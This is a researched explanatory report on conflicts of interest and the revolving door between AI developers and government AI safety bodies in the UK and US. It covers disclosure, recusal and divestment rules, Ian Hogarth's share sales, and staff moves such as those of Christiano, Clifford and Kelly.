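# Conflicts of interest among government AI safety staff: investments and the revolving door

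## What is a conflict of interest in a government AI safety body, and which rules apply?

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could sway an official's judgement, or that a reasonable observer could think does so. Most public bodies have rules about such interests. The problem is more serious than usual in government bodies that test advanced AI models, because many of the people who can do the testing learned how at AI developers, the companies that build the models. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often pay staff partly in shares, and some of the people who leave them for government later go back. Movement in either direction between a public body and the industry it deals with is called the revolving door.

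### The bodies, and what they can do to a company's value

The British government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce the same year. The AI Safety Institute replaced the Taskforce in November 2023, and the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute says it tests leading models before their release, informs policymakers, and has a budget of £66 million a year, more than £15 million for research grants and over 100 technical staff. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department, and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists,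 *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, put CAISI's funding at $10 million a year in mid-2025.

The UK institute was not set up as a regulator. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ruled out responsibility for release decisions and certifying models as "safe". Such a body can still affect a company's value. A finding that a model's safeguards fail could delay a launch or deter a customer, and benefit a rival. Advice to ministers can change costs across the sector. Grants, and any public spending on computing or outside testing, go to particular recipients. The founding paper also proposed that the institute act as a "trusted intermediary" between firms that cannot easily share information with one another, which would give it confidential material from several competitors.

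### Four conflicts

Four different private interests can arise in this work:

- Shares held now: a tester owns stock in the developer whose model is under test.
- Ties to a past employer, through loyalty or unvested equity (shares promised but not yet earned): a researcher grades the work of the team she left in the spring.
- Hope of a future job: an official softens a critical report because he means to apply to the company next year.
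- Confidential information useful to a company: a former tester knows how a competitor's safeguards broke, and her new employer would like to know too.

Any of these can be actual, potential or perceived. A tester who owns shares in a developer has an actual conflict once she starts work on its model. While she works on something unrelated, the conflict is potential, because reassignment to that model would make it actual. It is perceived when a reasonable outsider would doubt her impartiality, even if she has never thought about the shares. Rule-makers in both countries take perceived conflicts seriously, partly because nobody can inspect an official's motives.

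The remedies run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: declaring the interest | Secrecy, so that others can discount the official's view | The interest, and the power to act on it |
| Recusal: staying out of a decision that touches the interest | The official's hand in that decision | The interest, the post, and informal influence on colleagues |
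| Information barriers: limits on who sees which files | New access to secrets | Whatever the person already knows |
| Cooling-off period: a set time after leaving a job during which certain work, contacts or decisions are off limits | The use of fresh contacts and fresh information | The prospect of the job, merely postponed |
| Divestment: selling or giving up the investment | Any gain from a rise in its value | Friendships, outlook and career hopes |

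The ranking works best for financial interests. Staff who divest from a company may still hope to work there, and even a long cooling-off period doesn't address shares they own now.

### The British rules

The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019) applies to chairs and other non-executive members of public bodies. Members must ensure that no conflict arises, "or could reasonably be perceived to arise", between their duties and their private interests. They must publicly declare relevant interests, including those of close family, usually in a register. They must withdraw from discussing and deciding any matter in which they have a financial interest. The same applies to a non-financial interest if it might suggest a danger of bias.

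These duties apply to holdings of any size, but they don't include a general duty to sell. The appointee agrees with the body how to manage each interest. Ian Hogarth, who has chaired the UK body since it was the Taskforce, agreed in 2023 to sell AI investments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology applies the Code to him as a direct appointee of the Secretary of State, and first published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* in October 2024. A breach of the Code counts as a breach of the terms of appointment. Misusing official information can also lead to a claim for breach of confidence or a prosecution for insider dealing. Under the Code, each body writes its own rules on jobs taken after leaving.

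The institute's ordinary staff are civil servants, so the board members' Code does not apply to them. The Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare shareholdings that they could further through their post, and to follow their department's instructions on keeping or selling them.

The Business Appointment Rules cover the jobs that ministers and civil servants of every grade take after leaving government. Under the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, as updated in October 2025, the rules apply for two years after leaving to senior civil servants and for one year to staff at grade 6 or below, the grades beneath the senior civil service. Directors general and permanent secretaries, the top two ranks, must seek advice on every new appointment. Everyone else needs to apply only if they meet one of the listed conditions. Several of these closely fit the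 work of testing AI models: official dealings with the prospective employer in the last two years, responsibility for decisions affecting it, or access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors.

The decision-maker can attach conditions, impose a waiting period or advise that the job is unsuitable. A ban on lobbying and on work on government bids is standard for the most senior officials, and former permanent secretaries wait at least three months. Under the guidance, leavers are also expected not to work in a sector for which they held regulatory or commercial responsibility. But returning to a former profession or career is a mitigating factor, which applies to most recruits from an AI developer who later go back to one.

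The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) vetted ministers and the most senior officials until it closed on 13 October 2025 (ACOBA, 2025). According to the Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025), the Commission now advises civil servants at director general level and above, while former ministers apply to Sir Laurie Magnus, the independent adviser on ministerial standards. Departments handle all other cases, which are the vast majority.

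One of ACOBA's last published decisions concerned Michelle Donelan, the former science secretary who set up the UK institute. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) dealt with her part-time post at Fullbrook Strategies, a public relations firm that also lobbies. The committee advised her to wait 12 months from her last day in office before starting, and not to lobby or advise on UK policy, including policy on frontier AI models, for two years. Her old department had told the committee that AI capability had moved on significantly in the nine months since she left. If so, a short gap does more to protect technical secrets in this field than it would in a slower one. It does much less about contacts, which go out of date more slowly than models.

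The rules for civil servants are weakly enforced. The only penalty in the Cabinet Office guidance is that the Commission lists breaches on its website and in its annual report. *The end of Acoba* (Markson, 2025) reports that Isabel Doverty, ACOBA's final chair, warned on leaving that reorganisation was not enough and that the rules needed to be simpler and stronger.

### The American rules

American law is more detailed, and part of it is criminal. Under section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a federal employee may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which the employee knows he or she has a financial interest. This includes the known financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or a company with which the employee is negotiating for a job. Section 216 sets the penalties at up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful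 breach.

How far 18 U.S.C. 208 applies to AI testing depends on two phrases. Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), a "particular matter" must focus on specific persons or an identifiable class of them. A rule only for meat-packing plants qualifies, but a safety rule for all employers does not. By that reasoning, a test of one developer's model would count, a standard aimed at the few companies building frontier models probably would too, and general advice on AI and the economy would not. The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest. This is harder to judge for a body that tests by agreement, because an official could argue that a test result affects the share price only through later choices by the company and its customers.

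The bar has exceptions. The appointing official can grant a written waiver in advance, after full disclosure, on finding that the interest is too small to affect the employee's integrity. Advisory committee members can receive a separate waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. Small holdings are exempt, up to $15,000 if the company is a party to the matter and up to $25,000 if it is affected but not a party. The Office of Government Ethics raised the first limit from $5,000 in *67 FR 12443* (2002).

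Both exemptions require publicly traded securities, which for company stock means shares registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and listed on an exchange. Shares in a private company get no small-holding exemption, so $500 of them can disqualify an official when $14,000 of listed stock would not. The definition of a security covers common and preferred stock but does not mention options, a common form of pay at young technology companies. If a private company later lists, its shares can qualify, but only while the holding stays under the limit. The Office of Government Ethics gives the example of an employee whose stock rises from under $15,000 to $17,500 partway through a contract. The employee must then withdraw from the work, get a waiver or sell the excess.

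An agency that finds a substantial conflict can also order the employee to sell the investment. The employee may be able to defer tax on the gain by reinvesting the proceeds in government bonds or diversified funds, but must get a certificate of divestiture before selling. Someone who sells without a certificate before taking up the post, even to avoid a conflict, loses the deferral.

An employee who has sold their shares in a company may still have a conflict of interest if they recently worked there. Under 5 CFR 2635.502, the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), an employee should stay out of matters involving specific parties when one of them is a recent former employer and a reasonable person would question the employee's impartiality. This recusal lasts for one year after the employee resigned from the company, or two years if the company made a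 "covered payment", broadly a special payment on the way into government, according to the regulation's text as CustomsMobile reproduces it. An agency can override the one-year recusal if the government's interest in having the employee do the work outweighs the doubt about impartiality. One factor is how hard it would be to give the work to someone else, which will often be very hard in a small team of specialists. The regulation expressly excludes the employee's reputation for honesty as a factor.

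Section 207 of the same *Title 18* of the U.S. Code restricts former employees' contact with the government but not their choice of employer. If they worked personally and substantially on a matter involving specific parties, they may never contact federal officials on someone else's behalf with intent to influence them on that matter. The ban lasts two years for such matters that were only under their official responsibility during their final year in government. Senior staff, whom the statute defines mainly by pay, may not lobby their old department on any matter for one year. These rules do not stop a former tester from advising colleagues inside a new company, although separate rules protect trade secrets and other non-public information.

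### One invented recruit

Suppose a researcher leaves an unlisted AI developer but keeps $200,000 of its shares. She tests models for the government for two years, then joins a second developer whose models she has also tested.

At the US institute, section 208 bars her from working on her old employer's models from the first day, and it may bar her from working on competitors' models too. In the ethics office's example, a drug reviewer with $20,000 of stock in a rival manufacturer may take part only because of the $25,000 exemption, which does not cover unlisted shares like hers. There are only a handful of frontier developers to test, so she might have very little left to do. Her realistic choices are to get a waiver or to sell the shares, which requires a buyer and often the company's consent.

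Once she has sold, the one-year rule still bars her from work involving her old employer unless the agency authorises her to take part. After that year she can test its models, regardless of her feelings about the people there. In her second year she starts talking to the other developer, and section 208 applies again once those talks become negotiations. Privately hoping to work there does not trigger any rule, though she may have had that hope since she arrived. She can start the new job the day after she leaves. She may not contact the government on her new employer's behalf about the tests she ran, though it is arguable whether a test of the company's next model would be the same matter.

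At the UK institute, much more depends on her manager. She declares the shares, and the department decides whether she keeps them and what she works on. Suppose she leaves at grade 7, one step below grade 6. The Business Appointment Rules cover her for a year, and she has to apply because she dealt with her new employer as an official and saw its competitors' sensitive information. The department could make her wait, limit her new role or advise against taking it. Her earlier career in industry counts in her favour. Outsiders are unlikely to learn what the department decided, because it only has to publish its advice for the senior civil service and above. If she takes a year off first, she doesn't have to apply, and only her duty of confidentiality remains.

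## What did Ian Hogarth agree to sell, and what did the arrangement leave in place?

Ian Hogarth, the first chair of the Taskforce, had the same problem as the invented recruit, but on a much larger scale. He founded the live music start-up Songkick, co-founded the venture capital firm Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. When he was appointed, Tech Monitor reported that he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups. He had also publicly criticized how fast companies were building powerful AI, and he owned part of some of those companies.

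Ian Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models (general-purpose models trained on huge amounts of data) and in companies making safety tools for them, according to a note at the end of the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, which announced his appointment on 18 June 2023. Measures to deal with each conflict would take effect from the start of his role. He would report to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, with £100 million of initial funding and the authority to make decisions quickly. AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models.

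### The holdings in scope

Hogarth went through every investment he had made with Sarah Munby, the department's permanent secretary, or most senior civil servant. Together they worked out which ones fell within the Taskforce's work, as he told peers in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Four did, according to the register of interests that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later published:

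- Anthropic, which develops the Claude models
- Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion
- Conjecture, an AI safety start-up
- Lakera, which sells security software for AI applications

Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his investment in Faculty, a British AI consultancy, although the department had judged it out of scope. The department gives no reason for that sale, but one possible reason is that a company with no models to test can still be a supplier to a testing body.

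For Stability AI, Hogarth instead arranged to receive no personal financial gain from his shareholding, and the department has not explained how. He may have promised the proceeds to charity, for instance, or signed over the right to them. Either would remove the profit motive, though he might still not want a company he had chosen to back to fail.

The Lords hearing in September 2023 shows why this holding was awkward. Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, gave evidence on the same panel and welcomed Hogarth's appointment. The witnesses discussed whether developers should release models for anyone to download and adapt, which was Stability AI's business. Hogarth praised some of the company's work, but he told the peers that open release was a business strategy and not altruism, and that criminals had adapted open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. His criticism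 doesn't suggest that he was protecting an investment. Still, government policy on open models mattered a great deal to Stability AI, and Hogarth did not name any companies when the committee asked about his conflicts.

Under the agreement's two other main terms, Hogarth would stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he held a financial interest, and he would not share non-public information from the role with outside interests. The first term is narrower than the duty to withdraw in the Code of Conduct, which is not limited to procurement. The department describes the published terms as the "principal requirements", so the full agreement may go further. On the published wording, though, only the Code kept him out of discussions about Anthropic's models while he still owned Anthropic shares.

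### The pricing rule

To deal with the delay before the sales, the department based the sale price on what the shares were worth when Hogarth became chair in June 2023, rather than when he sold them.

Suppose the chair's stake in a company was worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £300,000 when he sold it. He would receive £100,000, and the buyer would gain the other £200,000. The chair therefore has no financial reason to help the company before he sells, or to hold out for a better price. This is stricter than the American approach, which lets an official sell at the market price.

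The £200,000 still goes to the buyers, whom the department hasn't named. If one of them were a relative or business partner, Hogarth would have had a reason to care how far the shares rose. No published evidence suggests that any of them was, and a list of buyers would settle the matter. The department also hasn't explained what would have happened if a company had lost value. Read literally, a fixed June 2023 price would have protected him from the loss, if anyone was willing to pay it.

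To illustrate the sums at stake with invented figures, suppose that an AI developer's value rose 350-fold, from $5 billion in spring 2023 to $1.75 trillion. An early shareholder's stake would have grown less than that, because issuing new shares to raise money reduces the fraction of the company that existing shareholders own. If new shares had halved that fraction, a stake worth £100,000 in 2023 would have grown to about £17.5 million, ignoring exchange-rate changes.

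The size of Hogarth's stake is not public, so outsiders can't calculate how much he gave up. Only part of the loss came from the pricing rule, which denied him the rise in value between June 2023 and the date of sale. He would have missed the later gains after any sale, at any price. He told the Lords committee that there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then giving up valuable shares. The illustration also shows how large the conflict could have become if the government had required only disclosure and let him keep the shares.

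### What he kept

Hogarth remained one of the general partners who run Plural. He told the peers he was doing the government job on top of his day job. City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK* reported that he and his co-founder Taavet Hinrikus had each controlled 20 per cent of Plural's British management company until a restructuring put it under an Estonian parent company.

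The agreement let him carry on with his normal business at Plural, but he would take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He would also give up any direct economic interest in such companies, except as a minority passive investor in a collective investment vehicle, a fund that pools many people's money.

The exception makes sense for someone with a small share in a large outside fund, who doesn't choose the companies and may not even know what they are. It is harder to see how it applies to Plural, because Hogarth helps to run the firm and a general partner is not normally a passive investor. If Plural bought into an AI safety company, his colleagues would make the decision without him. The published wording leaves it unclear whether he could still share in the profit through Plural's own funds, though the department could easily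 clarify this.

The rule on confidential information has a more basic weakness. It forbids Hogarth to pass on what he learns, but he also helps decide what Plural buys. A chair might learn that an unreleased model is very good at drafting contracts and tell nobody. The next month, his firm might consider investing in a company that sells contract-drafting software. He would not have to recuse himself, because that is outside the institute's scope, but he could not forget what he had learned. There is no published evidence that Hogarth ever used information in this way, but it would be very hard to detect.

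He also declared roles as chair of Phasecraft, a quantum computing business in which Plural holds shares, and as a director of Unitary, Proxima Fusion, Oriole Networks and Hadash. The department neither named nor restricted his further financial interests, which it considered unrelated to the institute's work. His wife runs Supercritical, a carbon removal start-up, and has invested in other companies that the department also judged out of scope.

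Much therefore depends on which companies count as in scope. Hogarth had reportedly backed more than 50 AI start-ups, and the department listed four companies. That may well be right, since most AI start-ups neither build foundation models nor make safety tools for them. But Hogarth and the permanent secretary decided which companies were in scope, and outsiders can't check that decision without seeing which ones were left out. The AI Security Institute's work has also changed to include cyber misuse, human influence and the resilience of society to AI, among other subjects, and each new subject could bring more companies into scope. The government promised regular checks to keep up with such changes but has not published any results from them.

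### Sixteen months without a register

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, told Hogarth that some conflict was inevitable when someone moved from industry into a public role like his. She thought publishing the arrangements would protect him, and offered to write to the Secretary of State to suggest it. Hogarth welcomed the idea, but said the commercial handling of the sales was a reason to wait until they were all done.

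The committee wrote to the department on 22 September 2023, and Sarah Munby (2023) replied on 19 October. She and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but she would not publish it because she considered it commercially sensitive. She offered to meet to discuss the details. She also described the measures as still under way four months into Hogarth's job, writing that she and Hogarth "are putting in place appropriate mitigations for each one". The June announcement had suggested a quicker process, and Tech Monitor had reported that Hogarth would sell before he took over.

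There was a fair argument for some secrecy, because a seller is in a weak position when buyers know he has to sell, and shares in private companies are already hard to sell. But that argument only covers prices and buyers during negotiations. It does not explain why the department couldn't name the four companies, especially as it had already announced what kinds of company Hogarth would sell stakes in.

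The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published the register on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after Hogarth's appointment and almost a year after Munby's letter. It had opened its *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024) page four days earlier. For most of Hogarth's first term, the public had only a general promise that it could not check. The first global AI safety summit took place during that period, and the institute replaced the Taskforce.

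The register still gives no stake sizes, sale dates or buyers. The dates are the most important omission, because they would let readers compare the sales with the Taskforce's early decisions and see how long Hogarth chaired it while owning shares in companies it dealt with. It is certain only that he still had sales to complete in September 2023 and had finished the listed ones by the register's latest update in February 2025.

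The register's entry under "procurements" is "None declared", which does not show whether the Taskforce or the institute ever hired a company that Hogarth had backed. Checking this would require comparing their contracts with a full list of his past and present investments, which the department has not released.

Press criticism at the time was mostly about people at the Taskforce other than Hogarth. In October 2023 The Citizens, a campaigning non-profit, published an investigation of the Taskforce. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), which carried the findings, quoted the government's statement that Hogarth had a responsibility to deal with his conflicts, and then asked, "What about the rest of the group?" Some of its complaints were about financial interests, such as whether the adviser Paul Christiano still had one in OpenAI, his former employer.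 Others were about support for effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement, which is a set of beliefs rather than a financial interest. The department did not answer the question about Christiano or the request for comment.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) devoted a section of its report on large language models to conflicts of interest. After the government responded, Stowell wrote to the science secretary again, and Computer Weekly reported that she criticised the lack of action to guard against regulatory capture in key public bodies. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee discussed the former government adviser Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked whether some conflicts are too significant for recusal to manage. Hogarth's position at Plural raises a milder form of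 the same question.

### Is he still the chair?

Hogarth probably no longer holds the post, though the official sources conflict. The register lists a final term from 10 February to 9 December 2025. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a written answer to Parliament on 18 December 2025, the minister Ian Murray (2025) listed that term among appointments "that have now ended" and gave its time commitment as ten days a year.

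The institute's website lists Hogarth as chair. The page is undated, so it may be out of date, or the government may have reappointed him without updating the register. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a new vice-chair in September but did not mention a chair. Murray's answer is better evidence because it is dated and addresses the question directly.

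The latest version of the register is from February 2025. The government has since merged the department into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported, so any newer register would presumably come from there.

If Hogarth has left, it is unclear what restrictions still apply to him. Munby told the Lords committee that the standard business appointment rules would apply to Taskforce members when their terms ended, but those rules cover new jobs, and Hogarth kept his existing job. The published terms of his agreement do not include a waiting period before he or Plural can invest in the companies whose holdings he had to sell.

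## Who has moved between AI companies and the UK and US institutes?

Ian Hogarth's conflicts came from his investments, whereas several senior people at the UK and US institutes had worked for AI developers. Others joined a developer after working in government, and two people have held public and company roles at the same time.

| Person | Role at an AI developer | Public role | Published safeguard |
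|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind, before government | Research director, then chief scientist, of the UK institute | None |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI, before government | Chief technology officer, then vice-chair, of the UK institute; Prime Minister's adviser | None |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Anthropic, after government | First director of the US institute | None |
| Collin Burns | OpenAI and Anthropic, before government | Chosen to direct CAISI in April 2026, then replaced within days | None |
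| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, 2017 to 2021; OpenAI Foundation board from September 2026 | Taskforce adviser; head of AI safety at the US institute; later senior technical adviser | Recusal from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations |
| Matt Clifford | Anthropic, from September 2026 | Helped set up the Taskforce; chaired the research funder ARIA | Recusal and limits on using information |

"None" means only that neither the government nor the company appears to have published a safeguard for that person. Any of these people may have sold shares or stayed out of certain tests without an announcement.

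### From the developers to the UK institute

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director at the UK institute. According to his *Reflections on AISI*, he joined in December 2023 and officially started in April 2024, spending the months between on family travel and mathematics. He later became chief scientist.

In his first few days, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. His two former employers, Google and OpenAI, both signed them. Having worked at both, he was well placed to spot a promise that meant nothing in practice, but an outsider could reasonably ask whether he should have been working on the commitments so soon. Nothing suggests that he favoured either company, but the public doesn't know whether the department considered the question.

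Irving's job also became broader. At first he spent about 80 per cent of his time on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, but by the end he spent about 80 per cent of it across most of the institute's research teams. An official with such a wide remit would struggle to avoid his old employer's models for long.

About two years after starting, Irving announced that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He plans to start a non-profit for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and will keep advising the UK institute. Although he is not returning to a developer, the two roles could conflict, because the institute gives research grants and his non-profit might want one. When he announced the move, he had not named the non-profit or its funders.

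Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before helping to establish the UK institute. She became its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office announced that she would step back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She would become vice-chair of the institute, advise the government's AI Taskforce (separate from the 2023 Taskforce), and take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

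The announcement did not mention her time at OpenAI or how conflicts of interest would be managed. Her loyalty to the company may well have faded after almost three years in government, but a financial interest would not, and there is no public record of whether she had one. The government published a register of interests for Hogarth as chair and could do the same for her.

### The directors of the US institute

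Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, had been a White House economic policy adviser to President Biden and had worked on his executive order on AI, TIME reported when she got the job in February 2024. Under her, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST. She left in February 2025, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. She is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to *Elizabeth Kelly*, a profile by the conference organiser Concordia.

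American law allowed her to take the job. But if she negotiated the Anthropic agreement herself, the law permanently bars her from lobbying officials about it.

The published facts give little reason to suspect that the job was a reward for the agreement. OpenAI signed the same kind of agreement, and under these agreements each company mainly gave government testers access to its models.

Collin Burns briefly moved the other way, from an AI company to government. He had worked at OpenAI, and his LinkedIn profile showed him on Anthropic's technical staff from December 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to run CAISI and then replaced him with Chris Fall.

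Accounts differ on why Burns was replaced. MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to the commerce secretary in August, said Burns held the job for four days and that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic for his removal. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gave a milder account, in which the department picked Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding.

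If the Post was right, Burns lost the job because of where he had worked. The conflict rules would normally have required him only to recuse himself from matters involving Anthropic for a year.

Fall, by contrast, had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July 2026 after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, although Khanna cited press reports that the White House had forced him out too. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director. Neither Fall's nor Raman's reported career includes a job at an AI developer.

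### Paul Christiano's two roles

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and advised the Taskforce in 2023. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named him head of AI safety at the US institute in April 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

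VentureBeat had reported a month earlier, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff objected to the expected appointment and were threatening to resign. They reportedly objected to his links with effective altruism, an issue Byline Times had also raised in Britain. Selling investments or recusing himself from decisions would not have resolved that objection.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety practices. According to the foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining it.

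Axios also described his government work in the past tense, but the foundation called him a current senior technical adviser at CAISI. It said in a footnote that, in that role, he would recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. He would not need to do so if he had left, so he probably held both roles, at least in September.

The recusal is sensibly broad, since it keeps him away from tests of OpenAI's competitors, and bad results for them could help OpenAI. American criminal law probably required much of this anyway. If he is still a federal employee, section 208 treats the foundation's stake in OpenAI as if it were his own, because he is a director of the foundation.

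Other work at CAISI is harder to classify. If the agency asked him to comment on a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers, he would not be evaluating a model, and people could disagree about whether the standard is an OpenAI-related matter. Recusal also cannot remove what he already knows. The foundation noted that he had evaluated frontier models in government, including capabilities with national security implications. If some of those models came from OpenAI's competitors, he may know about their weaknesses while helping to oversee OpenAI.

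Christiano (2026) explained why he accepted the seat in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, but he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

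These words do not read like an attempt to flatter a new employer, but he did not mention CAISI or his recusal. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His recusal does not yet meet that standard, because CAISI appears to have published neither the recusal's terms nor any record of how it works in practice.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Much more is public about Matt Clifford, because two parliamentary committees demanded answers. He helped build the Taskforce and organise the 2023 AI safety summit, and wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. From 2022 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science.

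The January version of ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) also listed him as vice-chair of the UK institute's external advisory board. The entry used a name the institute had dropped eleven months earlier, so it may have been out of date. ARIA collects details of its board members' personal shareholdings but does not publish them.

The science minister Chris McDonald (2026) told MPs that officials learned on 31 July 2026 of Clifford's intention to join Anthropic. The officials assessed the conflict under the Code of Conduct for board members and in August agreed measures that would let him stay at ARIA. He would recuse himself from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop Anthropic from benefiting from what he learned at ARIA.

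Clifford's job at Anthropic became public on 2 September. As managing director of international affairs, he would be responsible for the company's dealings with governments outside North America. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that ARIA was also an Anthropic customer and held commercial licences with Anthropic and other AI providers.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, two days later. She called the overlap a "clear conflict of interest". She pointed out that much of ARIA's research involves AI and asked what would prevent the sharing of commercially valuable information, "intentional or otherwise".

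Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day, saying he did not want the Anthropic job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented the resignation as his own decision. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, according to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026).

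ARIA and Anthropic both defended the original arrangement. ARIA said the department had formally reviewed it and agreed robust measures. Anthropic said Clifford had no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them, because ARIA's executives handled them behind an "ethical wall" with outside lawyers. The Next Web found no evidence that Clifford had acted improperly and noted that nobody had alleged he had.

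Liam Byrne wrote to Reynolds on the day of the announcement (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). He asked what criteria the department had used and whether it had considered how the arrangement would look to Parliament and the public. He also asked the department to publish the assessment and to say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior policy roles and technology companies.

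McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September with a new set of terms for Clifford's last two months:

- He should stay out of discussions and decisions that could influence the wider AI sector in a way that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
- He should not let Anthropic gain from information he acquired as chair, and ARIA should not share sensitive information about Anthropic or the sector inappropriately.
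- ARIA should agree no partnerships with Anthropic, and he should stay out of any papers or discussions about potential ones.
- He should not use the chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile, or appear to do so.
- He should consider whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties at ARIA, and raise any concerns early.

ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight on any use of these measures, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board.

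These terms look stricter than the August ones, although the August arrangement had no announced end date. If fortnightly reports and a ban on partnerships were worth having for two months, a longer overlap surely warranted them too. McDonald described the August measures in only one sentence, so the full version may have been just as detailed. He did not include the assessment in his reply, but he asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the new department's handling of conflicts.

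His reply also covered only ARIA and left Onwurah's questions about AI safety to Narayan. None of the published terms mentions the UK institute, which works with Anthropic to evaluate its models, so it is unclear whether Clifford was still on the institute's advisory board when he accepted the job, or what happened to his seat if he was. The government announced Leung as the institute's vice-chair sixteen days after Clifford resigned, but did not say whether she was replacing him.

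Rishi Sunak, who launched the UK institute as prime minister, later took a paid, part-time job as a senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) lists the conditions. For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the UK government for Anthropic, initiate contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids and contracts involving the government. He could advise only on strategic, economic and geopolitical matters that did not conflict with his time as prime minister. A ban on using privileged information has no end date.

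ACOBA found no decision by Sunak specific to Anthropic, and did not think anyone could reasonably see the job as a reward. He told the committee that he would give his pay to charity. The two-year limits ran from when he left office, fourteen months earlier, so they lasted only about ten more months, until July 2026. Even so, Sunak, who had left office, had to avoid approaching the government for Anthropic, whereas Clifford was going to represent the company to governments while still chairing a public body.

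### How common are these moves?

The largest published count comes from *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (August 2026), by the Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group that opposes such moves. It listed more than 100 former senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14, Meta nine and Palantir three.

The count shows that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired many people who know how Washington works. It provides little information about the US institute because the officials came from across the government, including the Defense, State and Treasury departments. The group's definition of the AI industry also includes chipmakers, defence contractors, lobbyists and some investors. The count covers only one administration, and a rate can't be calculated without the total number of senior officials who left.

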